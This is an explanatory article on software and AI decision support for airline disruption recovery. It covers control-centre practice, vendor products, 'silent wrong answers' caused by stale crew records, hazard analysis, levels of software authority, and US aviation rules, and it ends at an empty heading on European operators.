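# AI Decision Support for Airline Disruption Recovery: Safety Requirements and Silent Wrong Answers

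## How airlines recover from disruption and where software helps

Airline disruption recovery means returning an airline to its published schedule after weather, a broken aircraft, missing staff or an air traffic restriction disrupts it. Airlines call a period of disruption irregular operations, or IROPS. Staff in the operations control centre, the room from which an airline runs its schedule on the day, decide on a recovery plan, which is a set of delays, cancellations, aircraft swaps, crew reassignments and passenger rebookings. Software now proposes many of these plans, or parts of them, and staff accept, change or reject the proposals.

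Most disruptions are small, such as a punctured tyre, a sick first officer or a late inbound flight. Storms are harder to recover from because they leave aircraft and crews in the wrong cities, and the airline has to put them back before it can fly its timetable again. According to The Points Guy's *American's winter storm cancellations top 9,000, now worst ever* (2026), one January storm struck five of American Airlines' nine hubs and led US airlines to cancel more than 20,000 flights between a Saturday and a Monday. By early Tuesday afternoon, American had cancelled another 879 mainline flights, about 30% of that day's schedule, and its chief executive expected at least two more days of elevated cancellations.

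### A storm day in the control centre

In *Airline Disruption Management*, Fogaça, Henriqson and colleagues (2022) describe in detail who does what in an airline control centre. They spent more than 240 hours observing the control centre of a major Brazilian airline, which flew about 900 flights a day with just over 100 aircraft, and they interviewed its staff. The set-up differs at other airlines. American and Qatar Airways, for instance, bring catering, ground handling and revenue staff into the same centre. At the Brazilian airline, a day with a storm runs roughly as follows.

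Dispatch supervisors start with the weather forecast, checking for anything that will limit a particular aircraft type on a particular route. Airlines may also run an algorithm over the forecasts and air traffic advisories to get a list of flights to cancel, and staff then make the choice. Afar's *Will My Flight Get Canceled Due to Bad Weather?* reports that insiders call this algorithm the "cancellator". Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, gives Afar a typical problem in which an airport has to go from 60 departures to 40, which means choosing 20 to cancel. A route with many daily flights is an obvious place to cut, since the remaining departures can absorb some of the passengers. At the Brazilian airline, cancellations on this scale are authorised by the duty manager, one person per shift who has authority over everyone else in the room.

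Once the storm arrives, most of the work falls to the operations controllers. Six controllers and two supervisors cover each shift. When one event turns severe, one or two controllers handle it while the others watch the rest of the network, so each controller's workload can rise quickly. Controllers depend on other desks for nearly every fact, such as how long a grounded aircraft will stay out of service, which crews still have legal working hours, and whether a flight has boarded. The supervisors check that the separate fixes are workable together across the whole network.

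Maintenance control talks to technicians at the airports and estimates when a grounded aircraft will be usable again. Controllers plan around that estimate, but staff told the researchers that it is sometimes wrong because someone misread a system or misdiagnosed a fault. Maintenance planners can also free an aircraft by deferring a repair, within legal limits, until night, when part of the fleet is on the ground for up to eight hours.

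Dispatchers prepare the flight plan and release for each departure, covering route, loading, weather, and any limits imposed by inoperative equipment. Under US rules, a dispatcher holds a licence and shares responsibility with the captain for releasing the flight. At the Brazilian airline, a dispatcher completes a release about every twelve minutes on a normal day, which leaves little time to redo releases when a flight's aircraft or route changes. One early employee described a day when a communications fault stopped outbound documents for a few hours and weather closed the main hub for two. Passengers and crews were in place, the aircraft had fuel, and airport slots were available, but the airline cancelled flights because it could not get the paperwork to them.

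Crew schedulers oversee every crew assignment for the next 48 hours. They probably face the strictest time limits of anyone handling the disruption, because crews run out of legal working time. At this airline, a crew that has finished its shift needs 12 hours of rest before it can fly again. The rest period starts only when the crew has accommodation, so a shortage of hotel rooms delays the next day's flights.

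Early in the day, customer service staff can often move a stranded passenger to a later flight. As the last departures approach, they turn to hotels, seats on other airlines and ground transport, all of which cost more. The controllers are also tiring by then. Their shifts last six hours, and one told the researchers that the incoming shift sometimes sees solutions that the outgoing shift no longer can. In the outage just described, controllers reorganised the network at night, when few flights operate. A separate crew recovery team repairs crew assignments from two days ahead to the end of the published roster.

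### Three problems that share the same parts

Researchers and software vendors usually divide all this into an aircraft problem, a crew problem and a passenger problem.

The aircraft problem is to decide which aircraft flies each leg and which legs to cancel. The solution must respect maintenance due dates, airport curfews and slots, and leave each aircraft in position for the next day's schedule.

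Airlines build crew schedules out of *pairings*, which are sequences of flights and rests, usually lasting several days, that one crew works from its home base and back. If the airline cancels a leg in the middle, the crew is no longer where the next leg begins. The scheduler can then call a *reserve crew*, which the airline keeps available with no flight assigned. At the Brazilian airline, some reserves wait at the airport, while others, on "standby", may stay at home but must normally arrive within 90 minutes of a call. The scheduler can also use *deadheading*, flying a crew as passengers to the place that needs it. Fogaça and colleagues found that schedulers preferred to extend the day of an arriving crew that still had legal working hours left, because a reserve crew that has been sent out is not available for the next problem.

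The passenger problem is to get people to their destinations using the seats that the other two solutions leave. In some countries, airlines are not allowed to bump an undisrupted passenger to make room for a disrupted one.

These problems interfere with one another because each solution uses something that another needs. Airways' *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (2026) describes a simple aircraft swap. An inbound aircraft is late, and controllers find another one for its next flight. Crew control must then check that the crew is qualified to fly the replacement and that the new times fit the rules. Dispatch must replan the flight for the new aircraft, and the ground team needs to know about the change. If the crew cannot fly the replacement, the swap fails. If conditions change during the checks, staff must repeat them.

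The Brazilian study describes a real case with more at stake. On a day when weather had closed several airports, a captain diverted towards an airport near his original destination, from which the airline could have taken the passengers on by road. This made sense for that flight alone, but the crew was close to its daily limit. If the plane had landed there, the crew and aircraft would have been stuck for at least 12 hours with no accommodation available, and the airline needed the aircraft at its hub for four more flights that night with another crew. The controllers had the captain return to the hub, giving up on getting those passengers to their destination in order to keep the later flights.

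Recovery decisions can also conflict in less obvious ways. A deadheading crew occupies seats that stranded passengers could have used. At this airline the minimum number of flight attendants depends on how many passengers are on board, so a fairly empty flight can leave one attendant short, but a rebooking desk that fills the empty seats can undo the crew scheduler's fix. When a scheduler borrows a crew from a later flight, that flight becomes "open", meaning it has no crew until somebody finds one.

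Vendors say that software makes this worse when it handles the three problems one at a time. SITA's *New acquisition brings proven AI disruption recovery to airlines worldwide* (2026) describes most existing tools as reassigning the aircraft, then finding a legal crew, then rebooking the passengers, with rework at every step. SITA, an aviation technology company, has a competing product to sell, but the Airways example shows why the complaint is plausible. Fogaça and colleagues watched several desks work at once, rather than in a strict sequence, and revise their answers as the others reported back.

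### Four kinds of software

Vendors now label most of what they sell to control centres "AI". The label covers programs that work very differently and fail in different ways, so anyone who has to approve a tool should first find out which kind it is.

A rule-based checker tests an existing assignment against written rules and reports the results to the people making the plan, but does not make a plan itself. GE Aerospace's *Network Operations Crew Optimization* includes a checker that flags breaches of crew legality, flights with no crew, missed connections within a pairing, and "pairing discontinuity", a break in the sequence such as one leg ending in a different city from where the next begins.

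An optimising solver searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies a written set of constraints. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) describes a research solver, AIRS.ACR, that represents aircraft rotations, maintenance windows, crew pairings and airport slots in a single mathematical model so it can recover aircraft and crews together. Commercial solvers often return several plans. In GE Aerospace's *Network Operations Optimization*, for example, the user compares the aircraft solver's candidate plans and chooses which to commit and which to exclude.

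Machine-learned predictors use patterns in past data to estimate, for example, the chance that a flight will run late. AviTrader reported that GE's aviation business was building one for the Spanish airline Vueling to identify flights at high risk of disruption across a fleet of 120 aircraft. A prediction only informs a plan, but if an airline feeds predicted delays into a solver, the controller sees the resulting plan and may never see the predictions behind it.

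The newest kind is the language-model agent, a program built around a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) that can read data, call other programs and carry out a task in several steps. Agents can inform or plan. One might explain, in ordinary English, a plan that a solver computed, while another might compose the plan itself. The two could look identical on a controller's screen, but the difference matters because a solver enforces the constraints its builders wrote down, and a language model on its own does not guarantee that its plan will meet them.

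### What vendors sell in 2026

SITA has been the most active buyer. On 1 June 2026 it announced that it had acquired Big Blue Analytics, the developer of OCC Assistant Manager (OCCam). SITA describes OCCam as a platform that weighs aircraft, crew, passenger and maintenance constraints together and produces ranked recovery plans in minutes, which makes it a solver in the sense above. SITA also says it is developing language models and agents to go on top of OCCam, and that it wants to "automate routine recovery".

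SITA claims that airlines using OCCam have cut disruption costs by "up to 30%", but it names no airline and gives no baseline. The 30% figure is a best case, and SITA doesn't give a typical one. Yet later in the release it applies a 25–30% reduction to a carrier with just over 100 aircraft and disruption costs of $70–80 million, and puts the savings at $20–30 million. A 25–30% reduction in those costs would save about $17.5–24 million. SITA adds that the tool tracks every decision so that an airline can measure its own savings. This would be useful, but the airline would still need an estimate of what the disruption would have cost under another plan.

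SITA has also agreed to buy Flightscape, the airline operations software business of the Canadian training and simulation company CAE, for $500 million. CAE announced the agreement on 26 October 2026 and expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Flightscape covers flight planning, crew management, operations control and ground coordination, and more than 90 airlines use it, according to Biometric Update's *SITA pursues one-stop aviation technology model with latest acquisition* (2026). The US regional carrier Republic Airways chose its crew and aircraft-movement modules, according to CAE's *Republic Airways selects Flightscape* (2025). SITA intends to connect the products in stages after the sale closes but has not published a detailed schedule. An airline that wants OCCam's plans to reach Flightscape's crew records should assume that connection still has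 to be built and tested.

GE Aerospace, better known for jet engines, sells four cloud applications that can run separately or together. One shows disruption and its costs live, and the others produce recovery plans for aircraft, crews and passengers. According to CAPA's *GE Aerospace staff data scientist* (2026), GE data scientist Evan Edwards told an industry conference in July 2026 that three major US airlines, which he did not name, use the company's network recovery solver. He said the software can draw on all of an airline's crew, flight and hotel records. GE Aerospace's *Airline Schedule Planning* page gives a reduction in disruption costs of up to 15%, again with no method or baseline. The two vendors' figures can't be used to rank their products because neither vendor explains what it measured.

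In July 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight, a navigation-data and flight-planning company that Boeing used to own, launched Airflow, which it calls an agentic AI engine for aviation (Jeppesen ForeFlight, 2026). Three agents for commercial airlines followed on 6 October. Trip Trading helps crew members swap trips. Target Mastery turns a planner's goals for cost, fatigue or reserve coverage into pairings and rosters. Augmented Ops Control helps controllers handle disruption by giving them a ranked list of recovery options with the reasoning attached. In the October announcement, the company promises "every recovery option" but does not specify whether a solver, a language model or some combination generates the list (Jeppesen ForeFlight, 2026). There is no operating record yet, because the company is still seeking airlines for a co-development phase and plans a broader rollout early in 2027.

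How much Airflow may do on its own is also not fully settled. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agents make recommendations and that human operators remain responsible for acting on them. The July announcement offers customers "as much or as little human control over key decisions as their operations require". Both can be true, because a person can be accountable for a decision the software carried out before they saw it. An airline would need to settle, for each decision, whether the software must wait for a human.

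None of the vendors discussed here cites an outside check of its performance claims, and trade coverage such as Biometric Update's *SITA buys AI platform to optimize airline operations* (2026) attributes the figures to the company without testing them. The figures may well be right, since planning for aircraft, crews and passengers together ought to work better than planning for each in turn. But the claims all concern cost and don't measure how often a tool produces a plan that nobody can fly. An airline could save 30% on an average disruption with a tool that occasionally produces such a plan.

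### Silent wrong answers

Suppose a crew is due to fly from Chicago to Denver, land at 15:40, and take another flight out of Denver at 17:00. The airline cancels the first flight because of snow in Chicago. The cancellation appears on the departure boards, but the crew record still lists the crew as arriving in Denver at 15:40 with plenty of legal hours left. A solver using that record assigns the crew to the 17:00 departure, even though they are still in Chicago.

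Nothing on the screen looks odd. The plan covers every flight and comes with a cost and a rank. A rule-based checker also passes the plan, because the checker reads the same record. GE's check for pairing discontinuity, which works from the airline's operational data, is designed to catch this sort of break, and presumably would if the cancellation had reached that data. If an agent attaches its reasoning, the reasoning will include a crew in Denver at 15:40, and a controller would need another source, such as a phone call, to find out that the crew isn't there. The controller accepts the plan and sends Denver's reserve crew out on a different flight. The problem comes to light shortly before 17:00, when somebody at the gate asks where the pilots are.

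This is a *silent wrong answer*, an output that looks normal and complete but is wrong, with no error or warning. A *visible failure* is a crash, timeout, refusal or error message that shows the user there is no usable answer. If the solver had crashed at 15:40, the controller would have lost the tool and gone back to phones and experience, which is a serious loss on a storm day. But the controller would have known immediately, while the reserve crew was still in Denver and there was more than an hour left to find an alternative.

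Jeppesen ForeFlight's chief executive, Brad Surak, made a related point when he launched Airflow: "General AI is confident, but often wrong." Part of his remedy is better inputs, and the company promised in its July release that every output will carry the "certified accuracy" of its aviation data. That accuracy is useful in a navigation chart but does little for the Denver flight, where the faulty input is the airline's own record of where two pilots are this afternoon. An ordinary solver working as designed can make the Denver error without a language model.

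The Denver crew is invented, and documented cases of a recovery tool failing in this way are hard to find. The closest evidence in the Brazilian study concerns the information such a tool would depend on. Fogaça and colleagues saw problems with flight status updates every day. Interviewees blamed mainly the inexperience of some staff at remote airports, and sometimes an airport team was so busy assessing a problem that it forgot to tell the control centre. Several delays could overlap and give the "false impression that all is well" while smaller problems built up behind them. Controllers coped by chasing the information themselves, especially from airports that had caught them out before. A solver connected to the same updates would use them as given unless someone had built in a check. This is an inference from how solvers work, and the researchers did not test it.

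## What harm a wrong recommendation can do

An airline considering a recovery tool needs to work out what happens when the tool is wrong. Safety engineers call this a hazard analysis. They start from a wrong output, trace how it could hurt people, and list each *barrier* on the way, meaning a person or check that could stop it. Wrong plans are more dangerous when a crew can fly them. The error in the earlier example would probably not have hurt anyone, because the crew was stuck in Chicago and the aircraft in Denver would have stayed at the gate without pilots.

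### Paths from a wrong plan to harm

Airlines made bad assignments long before they had solvers, so each of the main paths already has at least one barrier.

| Wrong output | Possible harm | Existing barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A crew whose recorded rest never took place | Tired pilots make mistakes in flight | The crew member's own fatigue report; the captain's refusal |
| A crew without the training or recent practice the flight requires | The pilots meet a situation they cannot handle | The scheduler's qualification check; the captain |
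| An aircraft whose open defects forbid the route | A tolerable fault becomes dangerous far from an airport | The maintenance release; the dispatcher's flight release; the captain |
| A rebooking that ignores a passenger's needs | A child or an ill passenger spends the night alone in an airport | Airport staff; the passenger or family |
| Crew locations that no longer match reality | Many flights lose their crews, and crews wait for hours on duty | Crews phoning in; schedulers tracing them by hand |

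The link to fatal accidents is clearest for fatigue. In October 2004 a Corporate Airlines turboprop crashed on approach to Kirksville, Missouri, killing 13 of the 15 people on board. FlightGlobal reported that US investigators counted fatigue as a contributing cause even though the crew's rest and duty times were legal. A rule-based checker would have passed that crew even with accurate records. The remaining safeguard is pilots' willingness to report their own fatigue. *'Sooo tired'* (Werfelman, 2014) lists fatigue among four contributing factors in the 2013 crash of a UPS cargo aircraft at Birmingham, Alabama, which killed both pilots. The Washington Examiner's *Safety board finds multiple errors in UPS crash* reports a union survey in which 88% of pilots feared that reporting fatigue would invite adverse scrutiny. The union had an interest in the result, but self-reporting would be a weak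 safeguard even if the true figure were half that.

An Air India flight in July 2024 shows how an ordinary same-day repair can produce an unqualified crew. According to ch-aviation's *Air India fined for flight crew training violation*, a trainee pilot was due to fly from Mumbai to Riyadh with a training captain, who called in sick. The airline substituted a captain who was not a trainer. The two pilots realised this only during the flight, and then reported it. *Penalty to Airlines* (2024), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, lists fines totalling 9.9 million rupees and remedies that include a software lock to stop junior rostering staff from overriding system restrictions. This suggests that somebody overrode a relevant restriction in the software, in which case the wrong answer came from a person. But two licensed pilots failed to notice the mistake before take-off, and they could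 have missed the same mistake from a solver.

On the aircraft path, the nearest case involves a missing certification. In August 2015, American Airlines sent an Airbus A321 from Los Angeles to Honolulu without the approval required for flights so far from a diversion airport. The airline had switched aircraft types on the Hawaii route only about two weeks earlier. The Associated Press (2015) reported that an employee on the ground noticed the mistake while the aircraft was on its way. The flight landed safely. *American Airlines Admits to Plane Mistake* (ABC7 News) reports that American said it had since revised its software to identify the correct aircraft for each route. An open defect restricts an aircraft in a similar way, but it can appear or disappear within a day, so a record of it is more likely to be out of date. No documented case of a planning tool missing an open defect has turned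 up yet.

The passenger path is based only on reasoning. A tool that treats all passengers as interchangeable might give a child travelling alone an overnight connection, and neither the captain nor the dispatcher has any reason to look at that booking. Only the airport staff could catch the mistake, and on a storm day they face a queue of hundreds. The network path occurred at Southwest Airlines in December 2022. The pilots' union president, Murray (2023), reports in *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* that the airline's scheduling systems assigned crews wrongly or lost track of them.

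### Why a silent error is a separate hazard

A visible failure can lead to some of the same harms, because controllers working from phones and spreadsheets make mistakes too. But it starts the fallback procedure, so staff can slow down, call in help and cancel flights they cannot plan properly. Staff carry out a silent wrong answer without starting any such procedure, and the result goes into the records the tool uses to compute its next plan.

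Suppose the controller accepts the plan at 15:45, and the records now show that the 17:00 flight from Denver to Seattle has a crew. At 16:15 the tool runs again. It assigns the same two pilots to a flight out of Seattle the next morning, moves 30 stranded passengers onto the 17:00, and schedules the aircraft to be in Seattle overnight. By the time the gate agent asks where the pilots are, the airline has a second flight with no crew, 30 passengers who have given up other seats, and an aircraft in the wrong city for the morning.

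Running the tool again would not have exposed the error. Each run makes the passenger bookings, aircraft rotation and crew roster more consistent with one another, because all three are now based on the 17:00 flight leaving. A controller who compared them would find no contradiction.

One remedy is for the tool to withhold a recommendation more often and say why. For example, it could leave a flight unassigned if nothing has confirmed the crew's position for three hours. *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a Flight Safety Foundation discussion paper from a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, reports contributors' view that in some applications of AI in safety management, an explicit "I don't know" may be safer than a misleading output. But a tool can flag doubt only when its data contain some sign of a problem. The Denver record was recent, complete and in the right format,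 so a confidence score based on those properties would have been high.

### When two checks read the same record

Airlines rely heavily on second checks, but a second check is much less useful when it relies on the same information as the first. For example, a Boeing 737 that left Birmingham, England, for Palma de Mallorca on 21 July 2020 weighed 1,244 kg more than its load sheet stated. According to AAIB (2021), the UK's air accident investigators, a newly upgraded reservation system had treated 38 women with the title "Miss" as children and given each a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg.

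The pilots had a clue that the load sheet was wrong. It listed 65 children, while the flight plan had predicted 29, and its takeoff weight was 1,606 kg lower than the plan's. The commander thought the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had often changed their trips at short notice before the airline's Covid shutdown. Both pilots then calculated the takeoff performance independently, as their procedure required, using the load sheet's weight. Separate calculations can reveal a slip by either pilot, but these could not reveal an error in the weight that both had entered.

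The takeoff speeds were only one knot too low, and the engines produced slightly more thrust than the true weight needed in the calm wind, so the AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised safety. The airline had known about the fault for eleven days. Staff were correcting the titles by hand but did not work over the weekend, and an automatic correction could not change the titles of passengers who had already checked in. Two more of the airline's aircraft departed that day with the same kind of error.

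In a hypothetical storm, a tool makes 1,000 crew reassignments and 2% of them rest on a false record, which gives 20 errors. The crews' own checks catch 90% of these, leaving 2. If a second, independent check also catches 90%, the expected number falls to 0.2, or one error in every five such storms. But if the second check uses the same false record as the tool, it catches neither of the remaining errors.

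Even a small overlap in the data that two checks rely on lets more errors through. Suppose the second check depends on the false record in one case out of ten. Of the 2 errors that reach it, 0.2 pass for that reason. It also misses 10% of the other 1.8, or 0.18. The total is 0.38, nearly double the 0.2 that a fully independent check would miss.

The single figure of 90% also leaves out differences in how easily errors are noticed and when they occur. Crews will nearly always notice that they are in the wrong city, but they are much less likely to notice that a colleague lacks a qualification, as the Riyadh flight showed. False records may also arrive together, for example when an airport stops sending updates, so most of the 20 errors could reach the controllers within an hour.

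Some checks use facts from a source separate from the records being checked. *In the Matter of* (2005), a penalty decision by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one example. In 1999 an FAA inspector compared the computerised duty records of Trans States Airlines, a regional carrier, with its payroll and flight-test forms. The duty records for seven management and instructor pilots were wrong. One captain's printout showed six days of work in a month when he had been on duty most days. Another pilot testified that his record was "hardly ever accurate", so he checked his own log before accepting a flight. The inspector found no breach of the flight, duty or rest limits.

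The private logs worked because they did not depend on the company's software. But a solver connected to that software could not have read them, and would have treated a captain who had been working all week as available. The pilots did update the system when a scheduler called about a flight. That is reasonable when people make assignments one at a time, but it fails if a solver plans 200 flights before anyone calls the pilots. The FAA upheld a $25,000 penalty and rejected the airline's defence that it had used approved software.

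An airline can look for this weakness by tracing each check to the source of its facts. In the Denver example, the solver, the rule-based checker and any explanation from an agent all relied on the crew record for the two pilots' location, so they amounted to one check of that fact.

### Whether a licensed person makes the tool safe

A vendor could answer that a recovery tool is not safety-critical, because it only makes proposals and licensed people make the final decision. This is partly right, since the captain and, under US rules, the dispatcher can each stop a flight. The Trans States pilots stayed within their limits despite the false records, and staff will normally notice an error about a crew's location before departure because the crew doesn't appear.

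But a licence does not give anyone better information. A captain can judge her own tiredness, but she may be unable to tell from the cockpit that her first officer's recent practice has lapsed if the crew record shows it as current. In June 2025 India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, ordered Air India to remove three officials from crew scheduling. Outlook Business' *DGCA Asks Air India to Remove Its 3 Officials From All Roles* reported that flight crews had operated despite lapses in licensing, rest and recency, meaning the recent flying practice that the rules require. The Week's *DGCA orders AI to remove 3 officials for rostering lapses* (2025) reported that these lapses came to light in a review after the airline changed its crew software. The DGCA blamed scheduling protocol and oversight, not the old or new software. The flights had still gone ahead, even though licensed people made the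 final decision.

The accident record does little to settle the argument. A short search of accident reports and regulators' findings turned up no accident in which investigators named crew-assignment software as a contributor. The search did not cover the full databases of the AAIB, the US National Transportation Safety Board or NASA's confidential reporting system, so such a case may exist. Investigators might also establish that a crew was tired without asking which program had assigned them to the flight.

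The closest match in an accident report concerns software that scores fatigue. In November 2009, an air ambulance jet flying from Samoa to Australia could not land at Norfolk Island, its fuel stop, because of low cloud. It lacked the fuel to go elsewhere, so the crew ditched in the sea. Boats rescued all six people on board, according to the *Media statement* (2017) from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. ATSB (2017) identified 16 safety issues, including that the operator had put too much weight on scores from a mathematical model of fatigue and lacked the expertise to understand the model's assumptions.

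That model, called FAID, relies on the hours a person has worked over the past seven days. Someone who has barely worked that week gets a low score, even before a night duty. The ATSB found that the model then underestimates fatigue, "at times" significantly (quoted by Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, in *ATSB investigation report findings on use of bio-mathematical models of human fatigue*, 2017). The ATSB also found that the guidance supplied with the model did not mention this limit. The vendor published a warning in October 2017, eight years after the accident.

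A low fatigue score looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a wrong one is a silent wrong answer in a crew-planning tool. This matters for recovery because reserve crews may have had little recent duty, and a solver that ranked crews by such a score would favour some of them where the score is least reliable. This is an inference, and the accident is weak evidence against the software. The ATSB's main lesson was about weather and fuel planning, and SKYbrary's *WW24, vicinity Norfolk Island South Pacific, 2009* gives the direct cause as flawed decisions by the crew. Still, the operator's mistake is easy to repeat. Australia's aviation regulator, in guidance that the airline association IATA distributes in condensed form, advises airlines to validate any upper limit on fatigue scores in the operation where they will use it.

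A disputed case at Gulfstream International Airlines, a small Florida carrier, comes closest to showing a wrong record producing an illegal schedule. The FAA alleged that staff had copied logbook data incorrectly into an electronic duty-tracking system, and that the airline had then scheduled crews beyond their daily and weekly flight limits (AviationPros, *FAA Proposes $1.3 Million Civil Penalty for Gulfstream International Airlines*, 2009). The airline admitted discrepancies for ten pilots but denied that these had led any of them to fly or work longer than allowed (AviationPros, *Gulfstream International Airlines Provides FAA With Detailed Response*).

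An airline can reasonably count the licensed decision-maker as a safeguard where that person has information the tool lacks, mainly where a crew is and how tired they feel. For qualifications, aircraft restrictions and passengers' needs, it should rate the hazard as though staff will carry out whatever the tool proposes, unless it can show a check that uses its own data source. Relying on the decision-maker also leaves out the network as a whole, because each captain decides about one flight. A plan can use up every reserve crew by noon even if each flight in it is acceptable.

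### How much the software may do

The hazard analysis should also settle how much authority the tool has over each kind of decision. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the software does | A decision it could suit |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows a fact or prediction and proposes no action | Warning that an open defect may rule out a route |
| Recommend | Proposes plans, which staff enter themselves | Extending a crew's duty day close to its limit |
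| Act after approval | Prepares a change and makes it once a named person accepts | Sending out a reserve crew |
| Act alone | Makes the change and notifies staff afterwards | Holding a seat for a passenger who will miss a connection |

The choice depends on how bad an unnoticed error could be, how long staff have to undo it, and whether anyone has time to check it against a separate source. Holding a seat scores well on all three, because staff can release it in a minute and nobody gets hurt. The airline would still want to exclude children travelling alone and passengers who need assistance, since a wrong booking can do them more harm. Sending out a reserve crew usually risks a delay at worst, but the airline can't easily get the crew back, so a controller should first ring the crew that the reserve was there to replace if needed. In Denver that call would have taken a few minutes and saved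 the 17:00 flight.

Extending a duty day deserves more caution because it could put a tired crew on a night approach, and nobody can undo the assignment after takeoff. The tool can find the option, but a scheduler should ask the crew how they feel before entering it. For open defects, the tool should give a warning rather than a ranked plan. Maintenance staff and the dispatcher already have the authority and detailed records to check the defect, but a ranked plan might lead them to assume that someone has already done so.

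Changes become harder to undo as departure approaches. Moving a crew between two flights is easy to undo when both leave tomorrow, and almost impossible forty minutes before departure. So the same type of change may need a stricter level closer to departure.

Time pressure is often the reason for giving software more authority, but it's a poor reason when the possible harm is serious. If the tool presents 40 changes and the controller has five minutes to approve them, each gets seven and a half seconds, which is not long enough to phone anybody. In practice the software is then acting alone, even if the airline calls it acting after approval, and the airline should ask whether it would have permitted that openly. If not, the tool needs a safe default for when time runs out, such as holding the flight, because a delay costs money and annoys passengers but doesn't put an unfit crew in the air.

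The Flight Safety Foundation's contributors advised using AI to support decisions rather than make them, running it first alongside existing methods, and widening its use in stages once it has proved safe. For a recovery tool, an airline could start each type of decision one level below what the analysis allows, and move it up only after comparing the tool's proposals with where crews and aircraft actually were.

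## The aviation and AI rules that apply

Aviation law in the United States and the European Union does not mention recovery software, and an airline does not need approval from the FAA or any European authority before using a solver to repair a schedule. The airline, not the vendor, still has legal duties when it introduces one, mostly about who controls a flight and how the airline looks for hazards. Regulators have published a good deal about AI since 2023, but nearly all of it is plans, proposals and guidance.

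### Who controls a flight in the United States

US aviation rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and Part 121 covers the larger airlines. It makes the airline responsible for *operational control*, which 14 CFR 1.1 defines as authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". On scheduled flights, sections 121.533 and 121.535 make the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for preflight planning, delays and the dispatch release. The dispatcher must also follow the flight's progress, and must cancel or redispatch it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. Section 121.663 requires both to sign the release, which they may do only if both believe the flight can be made safely. On charter flights, which do not need a dispatcher, section 121.537 makes the captain share responsibility with the airline's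 director of operations, who may delegate the work but not the responsibility.

These rules stop software from releasing a flight on its own. A tool can fill in every field of the release, but two people must sign it.

The joint responsibility of the dispatcher and captain covers only part of a recovery plan. Suppose a plan cancels 12 flights, assigns new crews to 20 and delays 8 others. The dispatcher and the captains share responsibility for the 8 delays and for releasing the 28 flights that still operate. Nobody has to sign a release for the cancelled flights, and the dispatcher does not have to approve which reserve crew is assigned to a flight. Crew schedulers make that choice, and they do not need an FAA licence. As the holder of the operating certificate, the airline is responsible for the cancellations and crew assignments. It may not assign a pilot who lacks the required rest or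 training, whether a person or a program chose the pilot.

### The duty to look for hazards first

Part 5 of the same title requires airlines to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks across the company. Section 5.51 lists when an airline must analyse hazards, including when it introduces a new system, changes an existing one or writes a new operational procedure.

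Under section 5.53, the airline first describes the system's purpose, operating conditions, procedures, required people and equipment, and interfaces with other systems. It then uses that description to identify hazards. Section 5.55 then requires the airline to assess the risk, design controls, and judge whether the risk will be acceptable with each control before putting that control in place.

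A tool that proposes crews for live flights is a new system on any ordinary reading of Part 5, although Part 5 does not mention solvers or AI. Letting the tool enter changes that schedulers used to type in themselves would change an existing system, and a vendor's update can also change one. Many of these tools run in the vendor's cloud, where the vendor can alter a constraint or retrain a predictor overnight. An airline can only analyse a change it knows about, so the purchase contract needs to require the vendor to announce changes in advance.

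For the Denver flight, the system description would list the crew record as an interface. A careful analyst would then ask what happens if the record shows a crew in a city it hasn't reached, and might require a scheduler to confirm the crew's position before the tool uses it. But Part 5 doesn't require that check, and it sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Nor does the FAA have to approve each analysis, although inspectors can ask to see one. Two airlines could therefore analyse the same tool, reach different conclusions and both comply.

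Section 5.57, which the FAA added in 2024, also requires an airline that finds a hazard in its operating environment to notify the outside parties it works with that could address the hazard. These parties could include the software vendor. Part 5 places no matching duty on the vendor to warn the airline unless the rule also covers the vendor, so the contract has to create one.

### Whether any approval covers the software

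The FAA approves some of the sources a recovery tool might read. Section 121.683 requires a record for each crew member and dispatcher, which an airline may keep on an FAA-approved computer system. Sections 121.97 and 121.101 require approved systems for obtaining airport data and reports of bad weather. A solver could use all of these sources without being approved itself.

An approved source can still contain wrong records, as the Trans States case showed. Approval means that a system is suitable for keeping records, but their accuracy still depends on someone entering the right facts.

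The FAA's main document on AI, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, is a plan for the agency's own work and the industry's. The FAA released it in 2024 after a series of meetings with industry. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the roadmap covers airborne and ground systems and sets seven guiding principles, including the use of existing civil aviation processes. The roadmap also separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use, because the second kind can change after testing. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports the FAA's view that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

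The roadmap imposes no duty on airlines. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA expected to follow the roadmap towards the end of 2024 with a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a certification path early. Such a statement would help a manufacturer seeking approval for an aircraft system, but an airline buying a scheduling tool usually has no approval to apply for.

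Flight Safety Foundation contributors noted that AI-supported safety tools lack clear approval pathways and suggested that organisations build structured assurance cases in the meantime. An assurance case resembles a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* and reported that both US and European authorities restrict AI to systems that are not safety-critical. This restriction is weaker for recovery software because no authority classifies the tool. The airline decides whether it is safety-critical, and an airline that considers only late departures will probably decide that it isn't.

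A formal approval would bring in an outsider who could find a missing rest constraint or an untested case, and a small airline may have nobody able to do that. But the experts in Hayes and Skogstad's study had doubts about certification. One pointed out that every round of training can create hazards that earlier versions didn't have. Another questioned whether it makes sense to certify a system whose behaviour evolves, though this objection does not apply to a solver with fixed constraints. Approving the solver also would not have helped the Denver flight, where the software worked properly and the record was wrong. An approval scheme would have to cover the airline's data and procedures as well, which would make it much like a stricter version of Part 5.

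### What European operators must do

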